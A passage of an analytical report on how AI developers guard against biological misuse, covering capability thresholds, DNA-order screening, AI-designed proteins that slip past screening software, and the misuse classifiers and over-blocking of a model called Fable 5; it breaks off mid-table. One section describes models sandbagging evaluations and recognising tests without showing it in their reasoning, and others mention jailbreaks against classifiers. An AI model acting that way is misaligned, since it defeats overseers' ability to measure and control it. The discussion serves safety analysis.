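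Anthropic treated the model as having crossed the first threshold, though it found this difficult to say with full confidence. It judged that the model had not crossed the second, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also concluded that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. This finding also applies to Fable 5, which differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards.

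The automated tests gave little remaining support to the argument that the model could not help. Anthropic had decided that matching the virologists' average on the Virology Capabilities Test would be notable, and Mythos 5 scored 56%, more than twice that average. The strongest evidence about new weapons came from a harmless exercise in which three plant disease specialists and three general microbiologists had 16 hours to design a defense against an imaginary crop disease. Each biologist worked with the model and a specialist in using AI. Two of the generalist teams beat all three specialist teams. Graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

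Anthropic took this to suggest that the model had cancelled out the specialists' advantage. That may be right, but six teams are weak evidence for it. If the two kinds of team were equally good, generalists would take the top two places one time in five by chance, and they could also do so if the specialists were still slightly better. No team worked without the model, so the size of the time saving depends on the graders' estimate.

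In a separate trial, however, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack with the model's help, and every plan had critical gaps when examined closely. Reviewers found that the model was weak at coming up with new ideas, recovered poorly from errors and often carried out plans despite having detected flaws in them. Anthropic gave most weight to the weak ideas and poor strategic judgment when it decided that the model had not crossed the second threshold, but it still added new safeguards for advanced biology.

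### A narrower threshold for new weapons

Two weeks before the release of Fable 5, Anthropic changed the second threshold. According to The Next Web, the threshold had covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers develop new weapons, and it now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August 2026 Risk Report, the company's periodic assessment of all its models, used the new wording and concluded that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the threshold. In terms of the inequality, Anthropic raised T at about the time m was reaching it.

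Anthropic (2026) justified the revision by saying that the new threshold would better track the threat it was concerned about. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* notes that the company presented the change as a clarification and not a substantive revision. The new wording has some merit, because "significantly help" is vague, and a good search engine might qualify. Under the new wording, a trial could at least test whether a team with a model can match a team with a world-class specialist. But a model that "may provide significant uplift" seems to fit the old description quite well, so it is hard to see the change as only a clarification.

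Zvi (2026), a commentator on AI, accepts in *Anthropic Risk Report* that replacing scarce experts is a reasonable main scenario, but objects to considering only that one. An attacker may need help with just one or two steps, which a model could provide without replacing any expert. Zvi would also like companies to honor thresholds even when crossing one seems harmless, because committing in advance is meant to prevent later rationalization. In practice, he expects them to change thresholds that get in the way, and to treat an obviously risky model as if it had crossed one.

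Anthropic's conduct fits the second half of that prediction, since it restricted the model's help with biology without declaring the threshold crossed. The new wording therefore made less difference to the public than it might have. But it also means that requests may still need to be judged even when a model is below the threshold.

OpenAI faced similar uncertainty in August 2026, when it slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all tie releases to some kind of threshold, but Gupta and colleagues point out that the companies define and test these thresholds very differently. A verdict under one company's framework therefore may not hold under another's.

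### Where expert judgment comes back in

Thresholds don't remove the need for judgment, because people have to choose the threat model, design the tests and interpret the results. Some of these judgments are close to guesses. By Zvi's account, the August report put the chance that a well-resourced actor attempts to design an unprecedented weapon at 1–10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1–10%, and the chance that somebody then uses the weapon at 5–20% per decade. Multiplying these gives between 1 in 200,000 and 1 in 500 for each actor. The overall estimates Zvi quotes, from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, are ten times as high, which is consistent with ten such actors. The top of the range is 400 times the bottom, and Zvi thinks several of the inputs are too low.

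Test designers also have to anticipate how a model might succeed. They test the steps they know are hard for people, but a superhuman model might find a route that avoids them. A milder version of this problem has already appeared. On one long virology task, Mythos 5 scored 0.77, slightly below two earlier models, because its answers were shorter and skipped small steps that the scoring guide rewarded. Anthropic did not believe the model was worse at the task. Its staff could tell the score was misleading because they understood the answers, and without that understanding they would have underestimated the model.

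Reviewers need the most expertise when the work is open-ended. One of Anthropic's main reasons for placing Mythos 5 below the second threshold was that it rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. When it went beyond the published literature, participants had to use their own expertise to separate promising ideas from speculation. Anthropic could not test the biological designs in a laboratory before the launch. A reviewer who fails to recognize a good idea will mark it as speculation, which makes the model seem weaker and supports the argument that it cannot help. This could happen more often the further a model surpasses its reviewers.

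The number of reviewers is also small. Anthropic reached the same verdict, with some uncertainty, on a later model, Mythos 5.1. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* found that most of the case rested on people's assessments of the model's judgment and ideas, and that these may have involved fewer than ten experts, three of them for chemical weapons. The members of such a small panel can all miss the same thing. But a developer needs the panel only when it has a new model to assess, so it could recruit a much larger one. More reviewers would reduce the effects of disagreement and chance, but they wouldn't help with an idea that none of them can assess.

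### Models that might hide what they can do

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This would lower its measured ability m and add the hidden ability to e, which nobody can observe directly. For its human-run trials, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without the usual training against harmful answers. Even this version considered refusing or underperforming on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though Anthropic thought the effect too small to change its conclusions. Anthropic also found that the model often recognized that it was being tested, and that its written reasoning did not always show this.

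How much sandbagging matters depends on its cause. A model that does poor work because it objects to weapons research might do equally poor work for a terrorist, at least until someone finds a jailbreak. A model that hides its abilities to escape restrictions is far more dangerous, because it could pass the tests and later use or share what it had hidden. Zvi expects people to catch conscious sandbagging over time, but thinks a model that merely lacks motivation would be harder to catch.

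The second kind of model is misaligned, so an argument about misuse depends on whether the developer can detect misalignment. This matters only when a model scores low, because a low score doesn't prove inability unless the model was trying. A high score proves that the model has the ability, whatever its motives. The objection therefore applies to Anthropic's finding that the model is weak at new ideas, but not to its finding of significant uplift.

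### Measuring outcomes instead of answers

Some tests avoid expert judgment because the result speaks for itself. Suppose that researchers randomly give half of a group of novices access to a model and ask everyone to complete a harmless laboratory task that uses the same techniques as a dangerous one. If a share p₁ of the people with the model succeed, and a share p₀ of those without it, then

uplift = p₁ − p₀

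The comparison would be valid even if no expert could understand the model's advice, because the graders don't have to understand it or even read it. A lab assistant can check whether the cells grew. Sandbagging remains a problem, since a model could give the novices bad advice.

One of Anthropic's tests, done on a computer, used Dyno Therapeutics' measurements of how well a set of RNA sequences performed an undisclosed function. Dyno gave some of the measurements to 57 human specialists and, later, to AI models, and asked them to predict the rest and design better sequences. Mythos 5's predictions beat the 90th percentile of the human participants, and one of its eight design attempts beat the best human. The scores were based on the sequences' measured function, so a strange but correct method would have earned full credit.

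This is the best reply to the claim that judging a superhuman model requires superhuman knowledge. But researchers can't run such a trial with real weapons. Gupta and colleagues accepted this as an unavoidable limit of their field and had experts estimate whether the plans would work. If a trial uses a harmless substitute, experts still have to judge whether success with it predicts success with a real weapon. They can probably do this for known weapons, whose production they understand, but it is much harder for a weapon that nobody has thought of.

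Such trials also need many participants. If 5% of novices succeed without a model and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 15%, they need about 140 people in each group. Gupta and colleagues had 35 to 49 people per group in each field, and their participants only had to write plans. A laboratory trial of that size takes so long that the developer may have a better model before the results arrive. The developer would then have to rely on a larger margin g or start again.

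### How long thresholds can postpone the problem

If a model is below a well-chosen capability threshold in some field, its developer can replace millions of judgments about requests in that field with one assessment of the model. Refusals in that field then don't require scalable oversight, which makes them an exception to the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of it. The exception still covers some recent models. In 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Sonnet 5, which is less capable than Mythos 5, to provide limited uplift to people who otherwise lack the ability to develop such weapons. The exception can also apply in one field and not another. In Amazon's study, only the radiological results warranted new safeguards.

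Capability thresholds only postpone the labeling problem for a model that is superhuman in the dangerous field itself. The delay is valuable if the developer uses it to collect labels and test graders while experts can still check them. But the delay may be short, given how quickly models overtook the virologists.

Uncertainty about a model's abilities is easier to deal with than uncertainty about its answers. A developer doesn't have to understand a superhuman model to decide, as Anthropic did with Opus 4, that it can't rule out the danger. But the developer then has to choose which requests to block, and it can't learn that from a test of what the model can do.

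## Screening DNA orders against lists of known hazards

Companies that make DNA to order already check each order against lists, written in advance, of genes from dangerous organisms and genes for toxins, and they hold back anything that matches. This screening prevents misuse without anyone having to judge an AI system's answers, so it counts against the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight, at least while the lists cover what attackers could use.

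### How the matching works

A researcher who needs a gene sends its sequence to a supplier as a string of letters, and the supplier makes and ships the molecule. The think tank IFP points out that a virus is essentially a stretch of genetic code in a protein shell, so the same service could supply part of a weapon. Researchers showed in 2002 that they could make poliovirus chemically. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) reports that by the mid-2000s, private groups had developed screening software that suppliers could use voluntarily.

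Governments decide much of what goes on the lists. In the United States, the health and agriculture authorities maintain a register of controlled pathogens and toxins, and the suppliers' trade consortium has a common screening protocol. *Beyond sequence similarity* (Abel, Alexanian and colleagues, 2026) explains that the lists mostly identify hazards by the organism they come from.

The software lines up the ordered sequence with those in a large database and looks for the closest one. A simple measure of closeness is

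identity = positions that agree / positions compared

If an order agrees with a known gene at 270 of 300 positions, the two are 90% identical. Under the usual rule, the supplier flags an order if its best match in the database is a "sequence of concern", and can otherwise clear it. Specialists review the flagged orders because some are false alarms, since dangerous bacteria also have many harmless genes. The supplier also checks who the customer is, which gives it a separate chance to catch someone with bad intentions.

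In terms of the four questions, the supplier has to judge a string of letters for every order. Software compares the string with the list, and anyone with the same list and program can repeat the comparison and get the same result. The result doesn't depend on whether the sequence came from nature, a student or a superhuman model, or on how the model arrived at it.

GEN's *Open Letter* (2026), dated June 3, called for mandatory screening and record-keeping for DNA orders. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed it, along with leaders of American DNA manufacturers, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

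### Where screening is compulsory

In the United States, screening is becoming compulsory for orders paid for with federal research money. A 2024 framework had already made screening a condition of federal life sciences funding, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, but it relied mainly on suppliers to attest to their own compliance. A May 2025 executive order required agencies to revise or replace the framework, and the White House issued the replacement on November 5, 2026.

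The new policy is much stricter about verification. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for finding them. It will also test the screening systems, in part by trying to defeat them. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that suppliers must use a verified system for orders of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of DNA), verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the customer's laboratory. These machines will have to refuse any job that a verified system hasn't authorized, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked.

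The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and it doesn't bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Two bills before Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could close this gap. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* recommends merging them into a law that covers every supplier. It also warns that a future administration could revise the policy, and that NIST's work depends on available funding. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reported that Drew Endy of Stanford University nevertheless called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

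The European Commission proposed similar duties in the European Biotech Act in December 2025. The act's text, published by the Council of the EU, cites "divergent or absent national rules" on screening as a problem. The act would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines, and would set up an advisory group on biosecurity, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Both the Parliament and the Council must agree to it, according to European Parliament's *European Biotech Act*. In June 2026, Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026) reported agreement on a companion directive. That directive covers genetically modified micro-organisms and organ processing, according to EMJ's *Council Advances European Biotech Act Reforms*, so the agreement did not make DNA screening compulsory.

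The United Kingdom published guidance in 2024 for both suppliers and users of synthetic DNA. The guidance sets out good practice but does not by itself create a legal duty. American rules may matter abroad, because foreign suppliers who want American customers have a reason to comply. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that this could spread screening worldwide without a treaty.

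### A test with AI-designed proteins

Similarity matching relies on dangerous sequences resembling known ones. AI protein design tools make this less dependable, because they can produce a protein that may do the same job as a natural one but has a rather different sequence. Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, tested how well screening software detected such proteins.

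eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reported that researchers generated more than 70,000 DNA sequences for variants of 72 legally controlled proteins and ran them through the screening software that DNA suppliers use. One tool initially flagged only about 23% of the variants. The researchers worked with four DNA synthesis companies to fix the weakness, and average detection rose to 72% after most of the software's makers had released updates. The average was 97% for variants that were more likely, according to computer predictions, to keep the original protein's function.

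The 97% figure is more relevant if the predictions are right, because a toxin that no longer works is not a threat. But nobody made the proteins in a laboratory, so the study did not measure whether any variant worked. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the predictions rate 400 of every 1,000 variants as likely to work, and the software flags 97% of those and 72% overall. It then misses 12 variants rated likely to work and 268 rated unlikely. If just 5% of those 268 work, the software has missed about 13 more working variants, which more than doubles the total.

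The study also tested disguised versions of known hazards, since all 72 original proteins were already legally controlled. It is good evidence that suppliers can repair list-based screening once someone finds a weakness, but it could not show how the software would handle a harmful protein unlike anything on the list. *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, published by the same team in 2026, reported that two of four updated tools could already handle a harder test and that the other two improved after further upgrades. It still called the development of other approaches urgent.

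### Screening for what a sequence does

The main alternative is to predict what a sequence does. Abel and colleagues call this function-based screening and define it as detecting sequences whose predicted properties suggest they could contribute substantially to poisoning or disease. They want suppliers to use it alongside similarity matching.

They think such predictions are possible because very few proteins do anything useful in a cell. A protein has to fold into a workable shape, with the right parts in the right places. Even for a simple task, such as sticking to one molecule, fewer than one sequence in 100 billion may work. The working ones share patterns that a model can learn, including some that don't show up as similar strings of letters.

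A supplier only has to rule out particular kinds of harm, so it doesn't need to know everything a protein does. Abel and colleagues propose small models that each answer one narrow question, such as whether a protein could disable the structures that make a cell's proteins. Each model would rule the function out, classify it as probable, or return no decision because its confidence is too low. A specialist would review the order in the last two cases. Abel and colleagues would start with toxins, which biologists understand comparatively well, and leave functions that depend on complicated interactions with the body until later.

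Adding more narrow models increases the number of false alarms. If each of n independent models wrongly flags a share f of harmless orders, the chance that at least one flags a given harmless order is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a supplier screened each order with 50 models, each with a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 40% of harmless orders would go to a specialist. Abel and colleagues therefore expect suppliers to need more general models eventually, but nobody knows how soon those models will be good enough.

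Function-based screening extends the list but still relies on it, because someone has to decide which functions count as harmful. Abel and colleagues name agreement on this as a priority. Guidance from the US health department, HHS (2023), made a similar assumption when it said that screening should grow to cover all sequences "recognized to contribute to pathogenicity or toxicity" as their functions are verified. Such screening could catch a new protein that causes a known kind of harm, but it would probably miss one that causes harm by a mechanism no biologist has thought of.

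The method is also much less transparent than similarity matching. A biologist can look at two aligned sequences and see where they agree, but usually can't tell from an unfamiliar sequence whether a model is right about its function. Abel and colleagues acknowledge large gaps in what researchers know about where these models fail. Most of the experimental data comes from natural proteins or close relatives, so the models are least tested on unfamiliar designs, which are the ones suppliers would most need them to assess.

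This resembles scalable oversight in the 2022 sense, but a small classifier trained to recognize one type of toxin has no aims of its own that might lead it to hide a toxin. The supplier still has to worry about whether the classifier is accurate and about customers who try to fool it.

### Checking the predictions in a laboratory

Experiments can measure the accuracy of a model's predictions. If a model predicts that a protein has lost its function, researchers can make the protein, or a harmless stand-in, and test the prediction. The result is valid even if nobody understands how the model reached its answer, as in trials that record whether novices complete a laboratory task.

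A supplier couldn't run an experiment for each order, but researchers could test the model on a sample. If they made 300 randomly chosen stand-ins that the model had cleared, and none of them worked, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such sequences work (the upper bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). Developers lack this kind of independent check when they ask a superhuman model whether its own advice on virology is dangerous.

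The 1%, however, applies only to sequences like those in the sample, and an attacker would look for something different. Tests of function are also hard to standardize, so two laboratories may disagree about the same protein. For some harms, the experiment is too dangerous to run. Researchers can measure what a single toxin does to cells in a dish, but nobody should build a modified pathogen to see whether it spreads. Abel and colleagues recommend testing versions that can't infect or reproduce, and safe substitutes where possible, but someone then has to judge whether the substitute behaves enough like the real thing.

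NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes SynthID Bio, a Google DeepMind proof of concept that puts a hidden mark in AI-generated proteins without spoiling their function. Checking for the mark requires neither a list of known hazards nor a prediction of function, and a supplier who found it would know that an AI tool had designed the sequence. But the mark doesn't show whether the sequence is harmful, and it only helps with tools whose developers add it.

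### What a physical checkpoint can and can't do

A person who wants to make a virus needs the physical material, no matter how much an AI model tells them. The best argument for screening as a defense against the misuse of superhuman AI is that a DNA supplier can refuse to provide that material even if refusal training has failed completely.

Even with screening, the model's knowledge still matters. If a superhuman model designed a sequence that was dangerous for reasons nobody had recognized, the supplier's software would have no basis for blocking it. The customer check is less affected, because a supplier doesn't need to understand a sequence to refuse an order from someone with no laboratory and no plausible purpose. But it can't do much about a legitimate scientist with bad intentions.

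Screening also has to happen wherever people can buy DNA. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* describes large differences in how well suppliers screen. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to identify sequences of concern correctly in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Those targets would still leave gaps, which may be why Sentinel Bio also wants to keep attackers from finding out which suppliers are lax. In the article by 王, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called screening one tool among many and argued for more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics.

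Other kinds of misuse have no such checkpoint. Someone who gets a working cyberattack from a model may need only a computer to use it. The argument from physical materials is therefore strong in biology and chemistry, but it can't support a general conclusion about misuse.

### Lists of prohibited topics for chatbots

A developer could give a chatbot a similar list of dangerous pathogens, chemicals and techniques, and train it to refuse any request that involves them. The advantages are much the same. Ordinary graders can apply the list, two graders will usually agree, outsiders can check whether the developer has followed it, and users know what the chatbot is meant to refuse.

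A dispute over American research policy illustrates why rules need a clear list. In 2026 the White House issued new rules on federally funded research with dangerous pathogens. It asks scientists to identify for themselves any work that could produce an agent capable of serious harm, and the rules appear to cover all pathogens. Even some supporters of tighter regulation feared that the vague wording would cause confusion, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter controls, said the policy could be too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

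The same policy also contains a fixed list of seven kinds of research that the government will not fund. It separately rules out funding for work on "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. A list can therefore include a hazard before anyone can create it, which makes lists somewhat more useful against superhuman AI than they might seem. But experts still have to think of the hazard before a model helps someone produce it.

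Hazard lists are harder to write for chatbot conversations than for DNA orders. A user can reword a request in many ways without changing the information it asks for, whereas someone who redesigns a protein risks stopping it from working. A disguised DNA order also has to contain the dangerous sequence or one that has the same function, while a conversation about a weapon may never mention the weapon. A list of pathogens would not catch advice on an ordinary laboratory method, and a list of methods would block most discussion of virology.

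A DNA supplier can also hold a suspicious order while a specialist reviews it and the customer answers questions. Chatbot users expect a reply within seconds, so a developer who wants to avoid difficult judgments has to use a broad list. Anthropic did this when it moved from a narrow list to blocking most biology requests to Claude Fable 5. A broad list may still work when the model knows more than any expert, but it blocks more harmless questions with each added subject. It also covers only subjects that somebody thought to include, and the attacks on cryptography that AI systems found in 2026 were not on any list of specific hazards.

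## Claude Fable 5's misuse classifiers, trained from written rules

Anthropic blocked most biology requests to Claude Fable 5 with misuse classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for prohibited content. A classifier learns from written rules, so it can detect a prohibited subject in wording that nobody listed in advance. The expertise its developers need depends on what it must detect. It is easy to tell whether a question is about biology, but even the experts who write the rules may not know whether the answer would help someone build a weapon.

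### How written rules become a filter

The developers start with a "constitution", a set of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. This resembles Constitutional AI, but the rules train a separate filter instead of the chatbot. For example, the rules might allow explanations of how vaccines work and prohibit instructions for growing a particular virus. A language model then writes many examples of allowed and prohibited text, and the developers use them to train a smaller model, the classifier, to score how likely new text is to break the rules. The developers choose a cutoff score at which the system steps in, and test the result on text the classifier hasn't seen. A lower cutoff catches more prohibited content but also stops more harmless requests.

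Anthropic published the first version of these classifiers in January 2025. One classifier checked the user's request, and another checked the answer as the chatbot wrote it, so the system could stop a harmful answer partway through. In automated tests, the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to under 5%. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that they raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. They also increased the computation required by 23.7%.

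*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes the successor, which saves money by screening in two stages. A cheap check covers every exchange, and a more expensive classifier looks only at the suspicious ones. The cheap check can be a "linear probe", a simple formula applied to the chatbot's own internal activity. The researchers set each system to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations and compared how well the systems resisted attacks. The best probe resisted attacks almost as well as the separate classifiers. Combining a probe with a separate classifier improved resistance and reduced costs, partly because the two tended to make different mistakes.

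Models also did most of the labeling. The researchers trained the probes on scores from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, and using more than about a quarter of the available examples did not improve the results. So people write the rules and check the results, but the training signal comes from AI feedback. This labeling is cheap and quick to redo when the rules change, but the trained classifier may inherit the labeling model's mistakes.

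### Blocking almost all biology at launch

Before Fable 5, Anthropic's classifiers blocked only a narrow set of queries about biological weapons. When the company released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it said it was no longer certain that this was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers seeking help with risky research, and its models had become better at real scientific work. Its tests had found that the underlying model could significantly help such attackers. For the time being, it kept Fable 5 from answering most questions about biology and chemistry.

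Anthropic wrote in the system card that it had put the classifiers' coverage and robustness first to launch sooner, and would work on precision later. In August, it explained that the alternative was to withhold the model from everyone for weeks or months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the company expected needless blocks to become less common as testing continued after the launch.

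New classifiers also covered hacking, work that would speed up frontier AI development, and "distillation" (using a model's answers to train a competing model). The older weapons classifiers stayed in place.

A flagged request usually gets an answer from a less capable model instead of a refusal. In Anthropic's apps, the request automatically goes to the latest Opus model, and the user gets a notice. That model was Opus 4.8 at launch and Opus 5 by August. Developers who connect to Fable 5 directly get a refusal with a reason by default, but they can turn on automatic fallback. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

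That average is a poor guide to what biologists experienced, since most people rarely ask about biology. In June an anonymous tester tried Fable 5 on 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a standard academic test, 15 in each of eight subjects, and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*.

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
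| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| Mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

One of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so the questions themselves were not the problem. The system blocked high-school biology more often than virology, which the tester emphasized, but with 15 questions in each subject, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in ten. The test shows more clearly that the system blocked biology questions mainly because of their subject. It blocked none of the computer security questions, perhaps because the hacking classifier responded to attempts to do something and not to textbook knowledge. The test used one coding tool at one point in time, so the rates may have been different with other tools or at other times.

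*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the blocking became a running joke and that some users complained that harmless requests had stopped their sessions mid-task. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that after one jailbreak led to US export controls, Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a classifier that stopped that technique in over 99% of cases.

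### What a fallback costs and what it prevents

Fallback makes broad blocking easier to justify because a false alarm costs the user less than a refusal would. Suppose that a request has a probability p of being harmful. Let M be the harm from letting Fable 5 answer a harmful request, and c the cost of needlessly sending a harmless one to a weaker model. Fallback is the better choice when

p > c/(c + M)

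If M is a million times c, the system should fall back whenever the chance of harm is above about one in a million. A refusal has a higher c, so the developer would need stronger grounds for suspicion before refusing. Zvi defended the launch along similar lines in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He thought Anthropic should reduce the false alarms, but pointed out that the practical alternative to getting Opus in 5% of cases was getting it every time.

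However, M should include only the harm that Fable 5 adds to what the weaker model could do, and for some virology that may not be much. Anthropic reported scores on two versions of the Virology Capabilities Test in the September system card for Fable 5.1. On the updated version, Opus 5 scored 55% and Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored 59%. On the older version, Opus 5 scored higher, 59% to 56%. The test therefore shows no clear difference between the two models in laboratory troubleshooting.

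Anthropic says that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help an attacker as much. That may well be true, but the virology test doesn't show it, so Anthropic's case for the fallback has to rest on other abilities, such as planning long research projects or designing molecules. A request that falls back to Opus also still has to pass the older weapons classifiers, which Anthropic uses on all its recent frontier models. Those classifiers have to distinguish help with weapons from ordinary biology, so the fallback doesn't remove the need to judge whether a request is dangerous.

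### The August rewrite

In August Anthropic narrowed the block. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that staff spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's rules, with advice from internal and external experts, to describe harmless uses in detail. They used the new rules to generate training data, then retrained the classifier and checked it. In the company's tests, the change cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. Users could now ask Fable 5 about lab results, symptoms and biology coursework, and health professionals could get more help with clinical tasks.

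After the rewrite, the classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and Anthropic said the model was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. The company described four kinds of content: clearly harmful, dual-use, very likely harmless and clearly harmless. At launch, the classifier blocked the first two, along with a wide safety margin of harmless requests. The rewrite narrowed that margin but kept the block on dual-use work.

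This made the classifier much more useful without requiring anyone to decide which virology is dangerous. A non-specialist can usually tell a question about a blood test from a request to design a protein. Distinguishing harmless from harmful research is much harder because both can involve the same steps. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against, and researchers developed the blood pressure drug captopril after isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic warned that sophisticated attackers know how to make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

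Fable 5.1, released on September 1, kept the same biological safeguards. Anthropic had announced in August that biology fallbacks in general fell by 85%, but its *Made with Fable 5.1* says that the safeguards fire 85% less often on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. Both statements could be true if such requests caused nearly all the earlier fallbacks. The reduction did little for working biologists, however, because questions about research and development in the life sciences still went to Opus.

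Anthropic changed the rules on hacking at the same time. Fable 5.1 can look for vulnerabilities in source code but not write exploits for them. Penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses) and searching compiled programs for vulnerabilities also still go to Opus. The company said that users of its coding tool would see about 60% fewer interventions per session. Some of that reduction came from allowing work that Anthropic had previously blocked, so the figure doesn't measure how much more accurate the classifier became. The company also chose a wider safety margin for hacking because the new model was more capable.

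### The missing miss rates

A drop in fallbacks alone doesn't show that a classifier has improved, because a developer could get the same drop by raising the cutoff, which would also let more harmful requests through. To tell the difference, outsiders would need the miss rate, the share of harmful requests that the classifier fails to flag. Anthropic said it had checked that the new biology classifier "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but it gave no miss rate in that announcement or in the one for Fable 5.1.

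Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed list of what a classifier misses would help attackers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its earlier weapons safeguards, leaves out information that could help them. A single overall figure would help attackers much less, and Anthropic has published one for nuclear weapons.

The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) gave Anthropic example prompts for testing its nuclear classifier. Because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, Anthropic generated hundreds of artificial test cases from the examples. Anthropic reported that in preliminary tests the classifier detected 94.8% of the nuclear weapons queries and flagged no harmless ones, and that 96.2% of its labels were correct overall.

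These figures also reveal something about the test. If every case was either a weapons query or harmless, and the only mistakes were the 5.2% of weapons queries that the classifier missed, then weapons queries made up a share h of the test such that

0.052 × h = 0.038

which gives h ≈ 73%. Real conversations contain a far smaller share. Few of the test cases were harmless, so the test was also weak at measuring false alarms. If there were 300 cases, for example, about 80 were harmless, and finding no false alarms among 80 cases is consistent with a true rate of nearly 4%.

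Nuclear weapons are also a favorable case for this method because government specialists have studied them for decades and can supply realistic examples of dangerous questions. A test of a biology classifier could include such examples only for weapons that experts already know about.

### One hundred harmful requests among ten million

When harmful requests are rare, even an accurate classifier flags more harmless requests than harmful ones. Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, 100 of them harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones, it will flag 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones.

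| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 99 | 1 |
| Harmless | about 10,000 | about 9,990,000 |

Only about 1% of the flagged requests are harmful. In general, if a share b of requests is harmful, and the classifier flags a share d of harmful requests and a share f of harmless ones, then

share of flags that are harmful = db / (db + f(1 − b))

For half of the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about 0.001%, a hundred times lower. The nuclear test, with 80 harmless cases, could barely rule out a rate of 4%, which would produce about 400,000 false alarms.

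This arithmetic makes fallback attractive, because about 10,000 people get a somewhat weaker answer instead of none. Human review of all the flagged requests would take around 15,000 hours at the hour and a half per case that SciHazard's experts needed, which is more than seven years of full-time work for one person.

A second classifier could leave fewer requests to review. If it caught 99% of the harmful requests that reached it and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, about 98 harmful and 100 harmless requests would remain. A small team could review those. But this works only if the second classifier doesn't make the same mistakes as the first. If both mistake the same vaccine questions for weapons work, the second removes few false alarms. Probes and separate classifiers tended to make different mistakes, so combining them could reduce this problem.

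The harmful request that the classifier missed is much harder to find. Reviewers who read 100,000 of the unflagged requests at random would have only about a 1% chance of finding it. A developer therefore can't realistically measure the miss rate by sampling ordinary traffic, and has to use test cases already known to be harmful. If experts could recognize the missed request when they saw it, the difficulty is the amount of review needed, which is scalable oversight in the 2016 sense. Reading all 10 million requests wouldn't help if experts couldn't recognize it.

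### General models against specialized filters

Screening also depends on how much the classifier understands. *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025), from the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), compared filters on the market with general chatbots, using a benchmark called BELLS. The researchers compiled 990 prompts, divided equally among harmless, borderline and harmful, and made more than 5,000 disguised versions. The filters ran as usual, while the chatbots received only a simple instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or benign.

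The table shows how often some of the systems recognized openly harmful questions in two categories, and how often they flagged harmless ones.

| System | Chemical, biological and nuclear | Hacking | False alarms |
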